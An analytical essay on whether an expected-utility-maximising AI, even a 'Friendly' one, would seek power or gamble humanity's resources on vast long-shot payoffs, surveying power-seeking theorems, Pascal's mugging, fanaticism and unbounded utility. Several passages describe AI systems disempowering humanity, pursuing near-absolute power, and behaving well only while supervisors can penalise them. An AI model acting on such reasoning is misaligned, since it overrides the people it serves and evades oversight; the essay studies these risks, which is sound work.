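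He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a more likely pick than 456,034, but still a very unlikely one.

Much of this depends on the assumption that Sia's feelings about one world are no evidence of her feelings about another. Knowing her opinion of a galaxy with a million happy cities, for example, wouldn't help us predict her opinion of one with a million and one. Few goals that anyone would want to give an AI are like this. If an agent's utility rises with the amount of something it can use resources to get, the worlds in which it has more resources tend as a group to have higher utility, and the even odds no longer hold. But the claim that utility rises this way is an assumption about what the agent wants, which Kruel's argument states explicitly in premise 2. Someone trying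 to derive the desire for resources from rationality alone can't assume it.

### When power can rank an agent's options

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), written partly in response to Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, Tarsney tries to defend what is right in the thesis. He too considers an expected-utility maximiser with random goals, but he doesn't assume that its utilities for different outcomes are independent. He requires only that the random process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything.

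Each plan available to an agent gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every final outcome. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He defines "wider" in four ways and asks how a random agent would choose between two positions when one offers a wider range.

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More likely than not to choose power |
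| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Certain to choose power (probability 1) |
| The same as in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose power as not |
| The same as in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not to choose power |

All-purpose resources such as money and computing power come closest to the second row, because they can raise an agent's chance of success at almost anything. An agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach such a position. Tarsney admits that real choices rarely look like this, since most of them open some possibilities and close others.

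He then proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. His proof for four possible outcomes compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

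An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, prefers the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome. Its expected utility there is 1, compared with 5/6 in the position that lets it make one outcome more likely. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we need to know something about the agent's goals before we can say which position is more powerful in a way that predicts the agent's choice.

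An AI that would give up nearly everything for a chance to outlast the stars resembles the agent that is hard to please, because it considers all ordinary outcomes about equally poor compared with the one it hopes for.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser prefers any other position to that one, because it could then bring about whatever it wants most. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted to try unless it already expects something very good without it, or would have to give up too much in the attempt. If future AI systems instead operate among many rivals, and none of them is close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they do.

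This exception matters for Kruel's question, which is about an AI already strong enough to decide who gets what. But Tarsney distinguishes having power over people from taking power from them. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and peppers, and who are each so meek that they would go along with anything another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarce when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

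### Wanting power enough to do catastrophic harm

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the one its defenders support. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
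- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad hopes to keep receiving a salary because money would help with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without wiping out competing states, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

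Thorstad has three complaints about Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown supports the wrong step in the argument. It answers people who say we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but it gives no reason to think the AI would try. An agent whose goal is to save the whales can also want to stay on and be in the best position to achieve that goal.

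He also shows that the counting changes easily if the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most rearrangements of any reward function now favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy solution. They could instead reply that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do.

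The second answer is surely right, and it is a serious problem for the theorems. Suppose we treat death by a red, a pink and a blue ghost as three separate end states, and let Pac-Man choose among them by going left. Three of the five end states are now deaths, so most rearrangements favour dying, even though nothing about Pac-Man has changed.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranging an agent's goals doesn't tell us how it will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who likes robbing old ladies, but Thorstad was never close to becoming that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. He thinks the same could be true of a superintelligent AI that learned its values in a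 reasonably good, though imperfect, environment.

### Rapid swamping

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true only if something overcomes whatever value an AI places on leaving people in charge of their lives. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the AI may weigh that harm properly, but it values some other goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh the harm.

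A Friendly AI doesn't underweight the harm, so swamping is the danger that remains, and it is essentially what Kruel described.

Suppose that disempowering people lowers an AI's utility by 100 units but gives it an amount w of resources for some other goal, which would otherwise get none. The gain outweighs the loss once the utility of those resources exceeds 100. How large w must be depends on the shape of the utility function.

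| Utility from resources | Amount needed to outweigh a loss of 100 |
|---|---|
| w | Just over 100 units |
| ln(1 + w) | About 2.7 × 10^43 units |
| 1 − e^(−w) | No amount is enough |
| 200 × (1 − e^(−w)) | About 0.7 units |

An unbounded utility function can lead to swamping, as the first row shows. It isn't enough by itself, because Thorstad's definition concerns gains that the AI could feasibly make, and the logarithmic agent may never find the resources it would need. An unbounded function isn't necessary either. In the last row, utility from resources can never pass 200, but less than one unit of resources swamps the harm.

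The difference is greater for plans that are unlikely to succeed, because the linear agent will accept any odds if the prize is large enough. The agent with a ceiling of 200 refuses any plan that has less than an even chance of success and yields nothing if it fails, however large the prize. A ceiling of a trillion would let it accept much worse odds, but not arbitrarily bad ones. A speculative project can outweigh the harm at arbitrarily small odds only if the utility function is unbounded.

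The theorems don't establish this premise. Turner and colleagues define power only for bounded rewards, and Tarsney assumes finitely many outcomes, which makes every utility function bounded. More fundamentally, rearranging rewards only assigns the same numbers to different states. Pac-Man's six assignments favour survival by four to two whether the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 or 10, 9.99 and 9.98. In the second case, he would give up very little to get his favourite outcome. Counting rearrangements can show which option an agent tends to prefer, but how much it would give up for that option depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

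### What the theorems still support

Turner and colleagues answer the objection that fears of power-seeking AI simply project human instincts onto machines. Pac-Man avoids the ghost under most reward functions, even though it has no instinct for survival. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also argues, without the mathematics, that AIs with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek power because it is useful, not because humans seek it.

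The best reply to the critics is that we can have good reason to worry about a catastrophe without proof that it will happen. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. If we don't know such an agent's goals, and it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, his results give some reason to expect that it will be inclined to seek it. Thorstad is right that this doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but he doesn't show that the claim is false.

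Defenders can also drop the assumption that goals are random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would reinforce those goals. If training works that way, Thorstad's point about rearranged goals is much weaker, because the bad goals would have a cause. But the case would then depend on evidence about training, and the counting arguments would add little to it.

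The reply is weaker when the AI is friendly, because we then know its goals. Carlsmith's default also applies to AIs with problematic objectives, and a Friendly AI has none, unless valuing good lives without limit is itself problematic.

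## Unbounded utility and small chances of vast payoffs

Whether valuing good lives without limit is a problem depends on what an agent with those values does when it has a small chance of a vast payoff. Decision theorists have argued about this since 1713, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described what people now call the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n units of utility, which is 2 units for one toss, 4 for two, 8 for three and so on.

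EU = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so an expected-utility maximiser would give up any finite amount of utility to play, even though it has only a one in 64 chance of winning more than 64 units. This choice doesn't seem much more sensible when the game is capped. If the game ends after at most 40 tosses, its expected utility is 40, and a quarter of that comes from games lasting more than 30 tosses, which happen about once in a billion plays.

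Bernoulli's prizes were money, and an agent that is risk-averse in money can put a modest price on the game. If the prizes are 2^n units of resources, an agent with u = ln(1 + w) values the game about as highly as 4.3 units for certain. But we can make the game's expected utility infinite for this agent by making the prizes grow faster. A prize of e^(2^n) − 1 units gives it exactly 2^n units of utility. We can build such a game for every unbounded utility function. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

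### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a case in which, unlike in the St Petersburg game, nobody knows the odds. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a vast number of people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however unlikely you think his story is, he can name a number of victims large enough to outweigh its improbability. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice.

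Giving bigger numbers lower probabilities doesn't easily solve this problem. A common way to assign probabilities gives higher ones to hypotheses that are simpler to describe, and some enormous numbers, such as a googolplex, have very short descriptions. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

Bostrom's 2009 version replaces the threat with a promised reward. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something worth far more. Pascal says how unlikely he finds this, and the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet is the better choice by Pascal's own figures. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, calls this a compelling objection to the kind of reasoning he goes on to defend.

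A maximiser doesn't have to pay the mugger. It might think that keeping the five dollars gives it just as good a chance of saving that many people some other way. This is a fair reply to the mugger, but it doesn't help much with Kruel's worry, because the AI would look for the most promising long shot available, whether or not a stranger offered it.

One commenter on AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's (2022) post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggested a more ambitious reply, a "leverage penalty" that treats vast payoffs as correspondingly unlikely from the start. If your chance of being able to save N people is never more than 1 in N, the expected number of people you save never exceeds one, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. That would defeat premise 3, which requires a payoff large enough to outweigh its improbability. The commenter wasn't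 sure how to apply such a penalty correctly, or whether it was a good idea. Christiano objected that a universe with room for that many victims also has room for that many ordinary people who all reason alike. Even their choice of sandwich would then have enormous stakes, though none of them would be in a special position.

### Ten billion lives against a long shot

Suppose an AI can either support ten billion good lives for certain or spend everything on a project that has one chance in 10^20 of making 10^40 good lives possible and otherwise achieves nothing. In the table, w is the number of good lives. The last column shows how many lives the project would have to make possible if it succeeded for the AI to be indifferent between the two options.

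| Utility function | Ten billion lives for certain | The project | Break-even payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = w | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^30 lives |
| u = ln(1 + w) | 23 | 9 × 10^−19 | About 10^(10^21) lives |
| u = 1 − e^(−w/10^10) | 0.63 | 10^−20 | None is enough |
| u = min(w, 10^35) | 10^10 | 10^15 | 10^30 lives |

The linear agent takes the gamble, which has ten billion times the expected utility of the sure option, and will almost certainly end up with no good lives.

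The logarithmic agent turns the project down because the payoff is far below its break-even point, which is a 1 followed by 10^21 zeros. The observable universe contains fewer than 10^100 atoms. For premise 3 to hold, a real-world project would have to be able to deliver that break-even payoff.

The agent in the last row takes the gamble even though its utility function is bounded, because its limit of 10^35 is so high that a 10^−20 chance of reaching it is worth more than ten billion lives.

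Some philosophers would rather change how an agent treats probabilities. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent converts each probability into a smaller weight before multiplying it by utility. If the weight is the square of the probability, the project's chance of 10^−20 counts as only 10^−40, and an agent with u = w turns it down. But the agent would still accept if the project promised more than 10^50 lives. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this kind of caution can't rule out every long shot if utility is unbounded.

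### A chain of small trades

Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a chance of some sufficiently great good, however small the chance. Beckstead and Thomas show how a series of reasonable-looking decisions leads to this absurd-sounding view. Suppose you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. You accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and you accept again, since ten times as much life seems well worth such a small extra risk. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

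Yudkowsky had published essentially the same argument in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, where he credited a comment by Wei Dai. If we start with ten billion good lives for certain, about 46,000 trades on the devil's terms reduce the chance of success to 10^−20.

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, their word for fanatical, and recommend going all the way down the chain. It can be timid, and sometimes reject a slightly lower probability of winning no matter how much larger the payoff is. Or it can be intransitive, ranking each ticket above the one before but not the last above the first.

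An agent with intransitive preferences would pay the devil for every trade and might then pay him again to get its first ticket back, like Omohundro's driver going in circles.

An agent with bounded utility is timid. Suppose the agent with u = 1 − e^(−w/10^10) starts with ten billion lives for certain. It accepts the first trade, for 100 billion lives at 99.9 per cent, because its expected utility rises from 0.632 to 0.99895. It refuses the next, for a trillion lives at 99.8001 per cent. Its utility is already so close to the limit of 1 that no number of lives would compensate for the extra 0.1 per cent risk.

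The logarithmic agent trades for much longer. It stops after about 990 trades, when it has a 37 per cent chance of 10^1000 lives and another tenfold increase is no longer worth the risk. But the devil can persuade it to continue by offering a bigger increase, so it is still fanatical.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that a fanatical agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Such an agent prefers a 10^−20 chance of some finite number of lives to ten billion lives for certain, and the same chance of infinitely many lives must be at least as good. They describe a future very like the one Kruel worried about. In it, people have reached the limits of technology and are confident, but not certain, that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can put their resources into a wonderful but finite utopia, or into research on achieving an infinite payoff. If they were fanatical,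 they would probably spend nearly everything on the research. They would keep going even as they grew more certain that it was hopeless, and would stop only when they were completely certain, which might never happen.

This conflict may not arise for a long time. Long-lived, flourishing civilisations are probably in the best position to find an infinite payoff if one exists, so for now a fanatic and a non-fanatic might both try to keep civilisation safe. They would pursue different aims only once people were secure and had to decide how to use all their resources.

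### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts such conclusions. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life by distributing bednets. You can instead fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, in the hope that blissful minds could run on it forever. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is the better choice even if your donation has only a one in 10^100 chance of making it succeed.

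He admits that he finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. This is a good reason to put less weight on the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, and also on the feeling that each of the devil's trades is a bargain, since those trades involve even stranger numbers.

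Wilkinson therefore relies more on the consequences of rejecting fanaticism. One is that multiplying every payoff by the same number can change which option is preferred, which he thinks shouldn't happen. The agent with u = 1 − e^(−w/10^10) prefers a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 lives to one life for certain, but prefers ten billion lives for certain to a 1 per cent chance of ten trillion. A critic might answer that scale does matter, because a failed gamble gives up one life in the first case and ten billion in the second.

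Another consequence, which is harder to dismiss, is that an agent's choices can depend on lives it can't affect. Take an agent with a different bounded function, u = w/(w + 10^10), where w counts every good life in history. It can add ten billion good lives for certain, or take a 10 per cent chance of adding a trillion. If there have been no other good lives, it chooses the sure option, which adds 0.5 to its utility against 0.099 for the gamble. If a trillion good lives have already existed somewhere, it gambles, because the sure option now adds only 0.0001 and the gamble adds 0.0005. The agent might therefore need to study ancient Egypt, or distant galaxies, before deciding what to do today. The exponential agent doesn't have this problem, because extra lives it can't affect shrink all its differences in utility by the same proportion.

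Wilkinson has a further argument for agents of that kind. Suppose an agent prefers a sure good of size v to a tiny chance of any payoff, however large. It cares about the total value of history, but it doesn't know how much value there was in the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley. The sure good brings history up to a given total only if everything else falls short by v or less. The gamble, if it pays off, can make up a much larger shortfall. When the agent's uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure good to bring history up to any given total, and more likely for some totals. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and nearly all of them agree that it makes an option better.

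So the agent should gamble. But it also knows that it would stop preferring the gamble if archaeologists told it exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, whatever they had found. Wilkinson thinks that it is irrational to hold a preference that you know every possible discovery would overturn, and that accepting fanaticism is less absurd.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose you hold a ticket for a St Petersburg game, and someone else holds a ticket for a separate game in which every prize is one unit lower. Your ticket is better. But once you have played and won, say, 64 units, you would rather have the other ticket, because its expected utility is infinite. You know in advance that you will want to swap tickets, whatever you win. By Wilkinson's own principle, your ticket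 can't be better after all. Russell proves that the principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

Russell also draws on joint work with Yoaav Isaacs that defends a closely related principle by appealing to the value of information. It seems that free information should never make a rational agent's prospects worse, but in the ticket example it does. If you look at your result before deciding whether to swap, you will always swap and end up with the worse ticket. You would do better to pay someone a small fee not to tell you what you had won. The principle, combined with the other standard axioms of decision theory, leads to maximising expected utility with a bounded utility function.

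Beckstead and Thomas offered a different argument for fanaticism, based on the idea that distant events you can't affect shouldn't change which of your options is better. Russell shows that this idea also fails in general. Let s be the result of a St Petersburg game (2, 4, 8 and so on), and suppose we also toss one extra coin.

| Gamble | Good lives if the extra coin is heads | Good lives if it is tails |
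|---|---|---|
| W | s | s |
| X | 1 | 2s − 1 |
| Y | 2s − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2s | 2s |

X gives one life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8 and so on, which is one life fewer than W gives at each probability. W is therefore better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. If distant events made no difference, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy would be better than X here and Y there. But both pairs produce the same number of lives, 2s, however the coins land.

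Versions of these principles that cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes are consistent with fanaticism, and with some further assumptions they support it. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept the restricted versions but not the general ones, and says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the full range of intuitions against fanaticism conflicts with some very plausible principles, but that an argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious principles.

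Christiano derives a contradiction from even fewer assumptions. He assumes that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, and that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something better improves the gamble. He doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function or transitive preferences.

For example, suppose a gamble pays 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16 and so on. Now suppose we replace each payoff with a coin toss between 0 and the next payoff in the series. Instead of 0, you get an even chance of 1. Instead of 1, you get an even chance of 3, which is worth 1.5 on average. Instead of 3, you get an even chance of 9. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better than the original. But it pays 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4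 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, exactly as before, which means the gamble would have to be better than itself.

Several readers replied that an agent could keep its unbounded utility function if it only considered gambles with finitely many outcomes, or gambles whose vast payoffs were unlikely enough for the expected utility to converge. Christiano thought his beliefs about the universe met neither condition, in which case the expected utility of every action might diverge.

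These results are a serious objection to unbounded utility as an account of perfect rationality, but they are weaker evidence about what an AI would do. The project in the central comparison has only two outcomes, 10^40 lives or none, so the linear agent's preference for it is well defined. If someone built such an agent, its trouble with infinite gambles wouldn't stop it from choosing the project.

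### The price of a limit

Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utility by far the easiest solution, but he adds that this is a claim about what we want, which we may not be free to choose. Yudkowsky had made the point about himself: "I love life without limit or upper bound." It is even harder to set a limit for an AI that counts good lives. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Infinite Ethics* that a person can answer Pascal by saying he doesn't want heaven infinitely much, but someone who thinks a world's value is the sum of the value of its parts can't say the same about a world with infinitely many good lives. The AI could still value every life equally but be so cautious about risk that its utility would have a limit even though value had none.

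Either way, once the AI's utility is close to its limit, the fate of further billions hardly affects it. For the agent with u = w/(w + 10^10), the first ten billion good lives add 0.5 to utility. When a trillion good lives already exist, another ten billion add about 0.0001, or one five-thousandth as much.

This matters for existing humans because they aren't necessarily counted as the first ten billion in the formula. If the AI has already created a trillion good lives elsewhere, losing everyone on Earth would barely lower its utility. A limit on utility reduces what the AI could gain from a speculative project, but it can also reduce V, the utility of leaving people's share with them. An AI with bounded utility might refuse to risk everything on a 10^−20 chance and still be willing to take Earth's resources for a more mundane project.

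A limit on utility doesn't get rid of every strange long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians record a long and happy past but can't quite rule out that someone forged the records to hide a terrible one. If the records are accurate, the world's value is already near the limit and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas if they are forged, helping a few people adds a lot. A bounded agent might therefore prefer a policy that helps a few people, and only if the records are forged, to one that helps everyone if the records are accurate.

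The utility function also needs a lower limit. An agent with u = 1 − e^(−w/10^10) can't get more than 1 unit of utility, but its utility can fall without limit if w can be negative. Suppose w is negative when a world contains more bad lives than good ones. At w = −500 billion, the agent's utility is about −5 × 10^21. It would give up ten billion good lives to avoid a 10^−20 chance of that outcome, so it is fanatical about preventing harm. Russell proves more generally that an agent must be fanatical about gains, losses, or both under a handful of plausible assumptions, including that unaffected past events don't change which option is better.

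### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simpler proposal is to leave the utility function unchanged and treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this approach protects people from Pascal's mugging. With a threshold of one in a million, the AI would ignore the 10^−20 chance and support the ten billion people.

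Monton's reason is that we only live once. Expected utility is a good guide to how a gamble turns out on average over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a very unlikely gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so very unlikely gambles can work out for the world as a whole even if they don't for any one person. This answer is much weaker when a single AI puts all its resources into one project, because there may be no other gambles to make up for its failure.

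The proposal to ignore small chances needs repair, because every outcome is improbable if you describe it in enough detail. An even chance of ten happy years consists of very many small chances of slightly different decades, and an agent that ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version in which the agent ignores only the extreme ends of the range of payoffs, except to break ties.

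Even the repaired version makes the threshold far too important. The agent prefers one life at a probability just above one in a million to 10^80 lives at a probability just below that threshold, however close the two probabilities are. It would also still give up any sure good for a large enough payoff at a probability just above the threshold, which hardly seems less reckless.

The main objection to ignoring small probabilities is that it can reverse an agent's preferences for no good reason. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million, and prefers a one in 600,000 chance of saving a billion people to saving one person for certain. Now suppose the agent gets the option it picks only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise nobody is saved. The overall chance of saving the billion is now one in 1.2 million, so the agent ignores it and picks the single person. But its choice matters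 only if the coin lands heads, and in that case it would rather have the gamble. Christiano calls such behaviour bizarre, and finds ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than giving up unbounded utility.

The same weakness makes a threshold unreliable as protection for existing humans. If there are a hundred trillion independent projects, each with a 10^−20 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a million. Whether the AI ignores them depends on whether it considers them one at a time or as a single plan.

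### When the AI is unsure which values are right

Designers who can't decide between these views might let the AI give some weight to each. Beckstead and Thomas show that this can bring fanaticism back. Suppose an agent handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and prefers one option to another whenever it is better according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions, and a sum that includes an unbounded function is normally unbounded too.

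Suppose the AI gives a weight of 0.999 to u = 1 − e^(−w/10^10) and 0.001 to u = w/10^10. Ten billion lives for certain are then worth about 0.63, and the project with a 10^−20 chance of 10^40 lives is worth about ten million. The AI takes the gamble, although it has almost no confidence in the theory on which the gamble is better. It could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most probable, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed. But a slight change in its confidence could then switch it from protecting ten billion people to gambling with their lives.

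## When expected utility has no defined value

An AI can weigh the lives of ten billion people against an unlikely payoff only if it can calculate each option's expected utility. If its utility function is unbounded, it may be unable to, because the sum that defines expected utility may have no finite total. This is a problem for premise 1 of the argument, that the AI maximises expected utility.

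Suppose an AI with u = w, where w is the number of good lives, has an endless list of hypotheses about how it might create them. Exactly one is true. Hypothesis n has probability 2^−n, and if it is true, the AI can create 4^n good lives.

EU = 1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 16 + 1/8 × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …

Each term is twice the one before, so the total grows past any finite number. If the payoffs were 1.5^n instead, the terms would be 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on, and they would add up to 3. So an unbounded utility function doesn't always make the sum diverge. It does here because the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

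Someone offered a St Petersburg game can decline to play, but an AI can't avoid the problem that way if its own beliefs produce the same kind of series. Suppose one action lets the AI collect whatever payoff the true hypothesis offers, a second gives it only a one in a million chance of that payoff, and a third supports ten billion people and leaves a 10^−20 chance that the AI will get the payoff by accident. Dividing every term of the series by a million, or by 10^20, still leaves a total that grows without limit, so all three actions have the same infinite expected utility. The same is true of any other action that leaves some chance of the payoff, including burning down the laboratory.

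A game with both good and bad outcomes can have no expected value at all. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), discusses the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. It works like the St Petersburg game, except that the outcome after n tosses is worth 2^n/n if n is odd and −2^n/n if n is even. The expected value is then 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which comes to about 0.69 if we add the terms in that order. The same terms come to about 1.04 if we take two gains for every loss, and about 0.35 if we take two losses for every gain. We can get any total by changing the order. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so it has no expected value.

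### De Blanc's theorems

Beliefs don't have to be contrived to have this effect. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that expected utility can also be undefined for an agent with an unbounded utility function if the agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations.

De Blanc's agent sends a number to an unknown environment and assigns a utility to the number it gets back. It has already seen the replies to a few inputs, and it gives some probability to every computable rule (one that a computer program could follow) that fits those replies. De Blanc assumes that these probabilities stay above some computable floor and that the size of the agent's utilities at least matches some unbounded computable function.

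The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(x) as the largest reply that any of the first x programs gives to a new input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function F is always larger than B. If one were, some program could compute its own position p in the list and reply with F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

De Blanc next turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces every reply the agent has already seen, then gives a new reply with a utility at least as large as the record. The probabilities have a computable floor, so 1 divided by that floor is also a computable function, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, the hypothesis contributes at least 1 (or at most −1) to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. Bounded utilities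 always have a finite expected value, so for a computable utility function in this setting, expected utility converges exactly when the function is bounded.

As in Pascal's mugging, an enormous payoff can have a short description. A program 200 bits long might calculate a tower of a thousand tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), and a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit would still give that program a probability of about 6 × 10^−61. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a shorter version of the proof, in which a program picks a utility at random, as in the St Petersburg game, and then searches through outcomes until it finds one at least that good. An agent that gives every program a nonzero probability must therefore give some probability to a St Petersburg game made for its own utility function.

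*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a perception, and its utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of perceptions. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. If arbitrarily high utilities are consistent with the agent's data, again in a sense a computer can check, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

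In the environments that de Blanc constructs, the huge payoff arrives whatever the agent does. Ignoring these environments and comparing policies only where they lead to different results does not make the comparison well defined. An open-minded agent also gives some probability to environments that give a huge payoff only if it next raises its left hand, and to others that do so only if it raises its right. In both groups, the payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the difference in expected utility between the two policies is also undefined.

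### The assumptions and de Blanc's ways out

De Blanc thought his most questionable assumption might be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared it to assuming that a person cares about seeing family and friends do well, but not about the people themselves. A Friendly AI should care about good lives whether or not it observes them, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. De Blanc suggested that the argument might extend to other utility functions, and it seems to extend to this one. If a computer could calculate the number of good lives from each hypothesis, the AI's list would include a sequence of hypotheses in which that number grows faster than the probability shrinks.

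De Blanc lists four possible solutions, one of which is to drop the assumption about perceptions. Another is to use a utility function that no computer can calculate, such as one that values a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. That length has no upper limit, but its expected value can still be finite. It is hard to see how this would help an agent that counts good lives. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution.

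His remaining suggestion is to consider fewer hypotheses, which physics might justify. Another commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* pointed out that only finitely many outcomes may be possible, if there is a maximum density of information and we can affect only a limited region of space before the heat death. Expected utility would then be finite. But an AI that was certain of those limits would assign zero probability to Kruel's escape from the heat death, and evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

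Kruel's argument therefore needs an AI that takes some extraordinary project seriously, but whose probabilities across all computable payoffs shrink fast enough for expected utility to be defined. Such an AI is possible. The linear agent with only a single long shot to consider was an example, and under premise 1 it should gamble.

### The expected value of the real future

Nobody could build an agent that considers every computable environment, but Wilkinson argues that more ordinary uncertainty about the future is enough to cause the problem. He considers the view, held by the agent with u = w, that the best option has the highest expected total value of all lives, whenever they occur.

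His quick argument is that somebody might one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, and any chance of that leaves the whole future without an expected value. He doesn't find this conclusive, because perhaps we know that nobody will ever play it. We may also think every outcome is possible without thinking every probability distribution is.

He puts more weight on a model of the distant future, past the point where we can infer almost nothing specific from our evidence. In this model, life has spread into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents them from affecting each other. In each period, every cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding a new one. Since a disaster in one cluster doesn't affect the others, civilisation as a whole becomes harder to destroy as it spreads.

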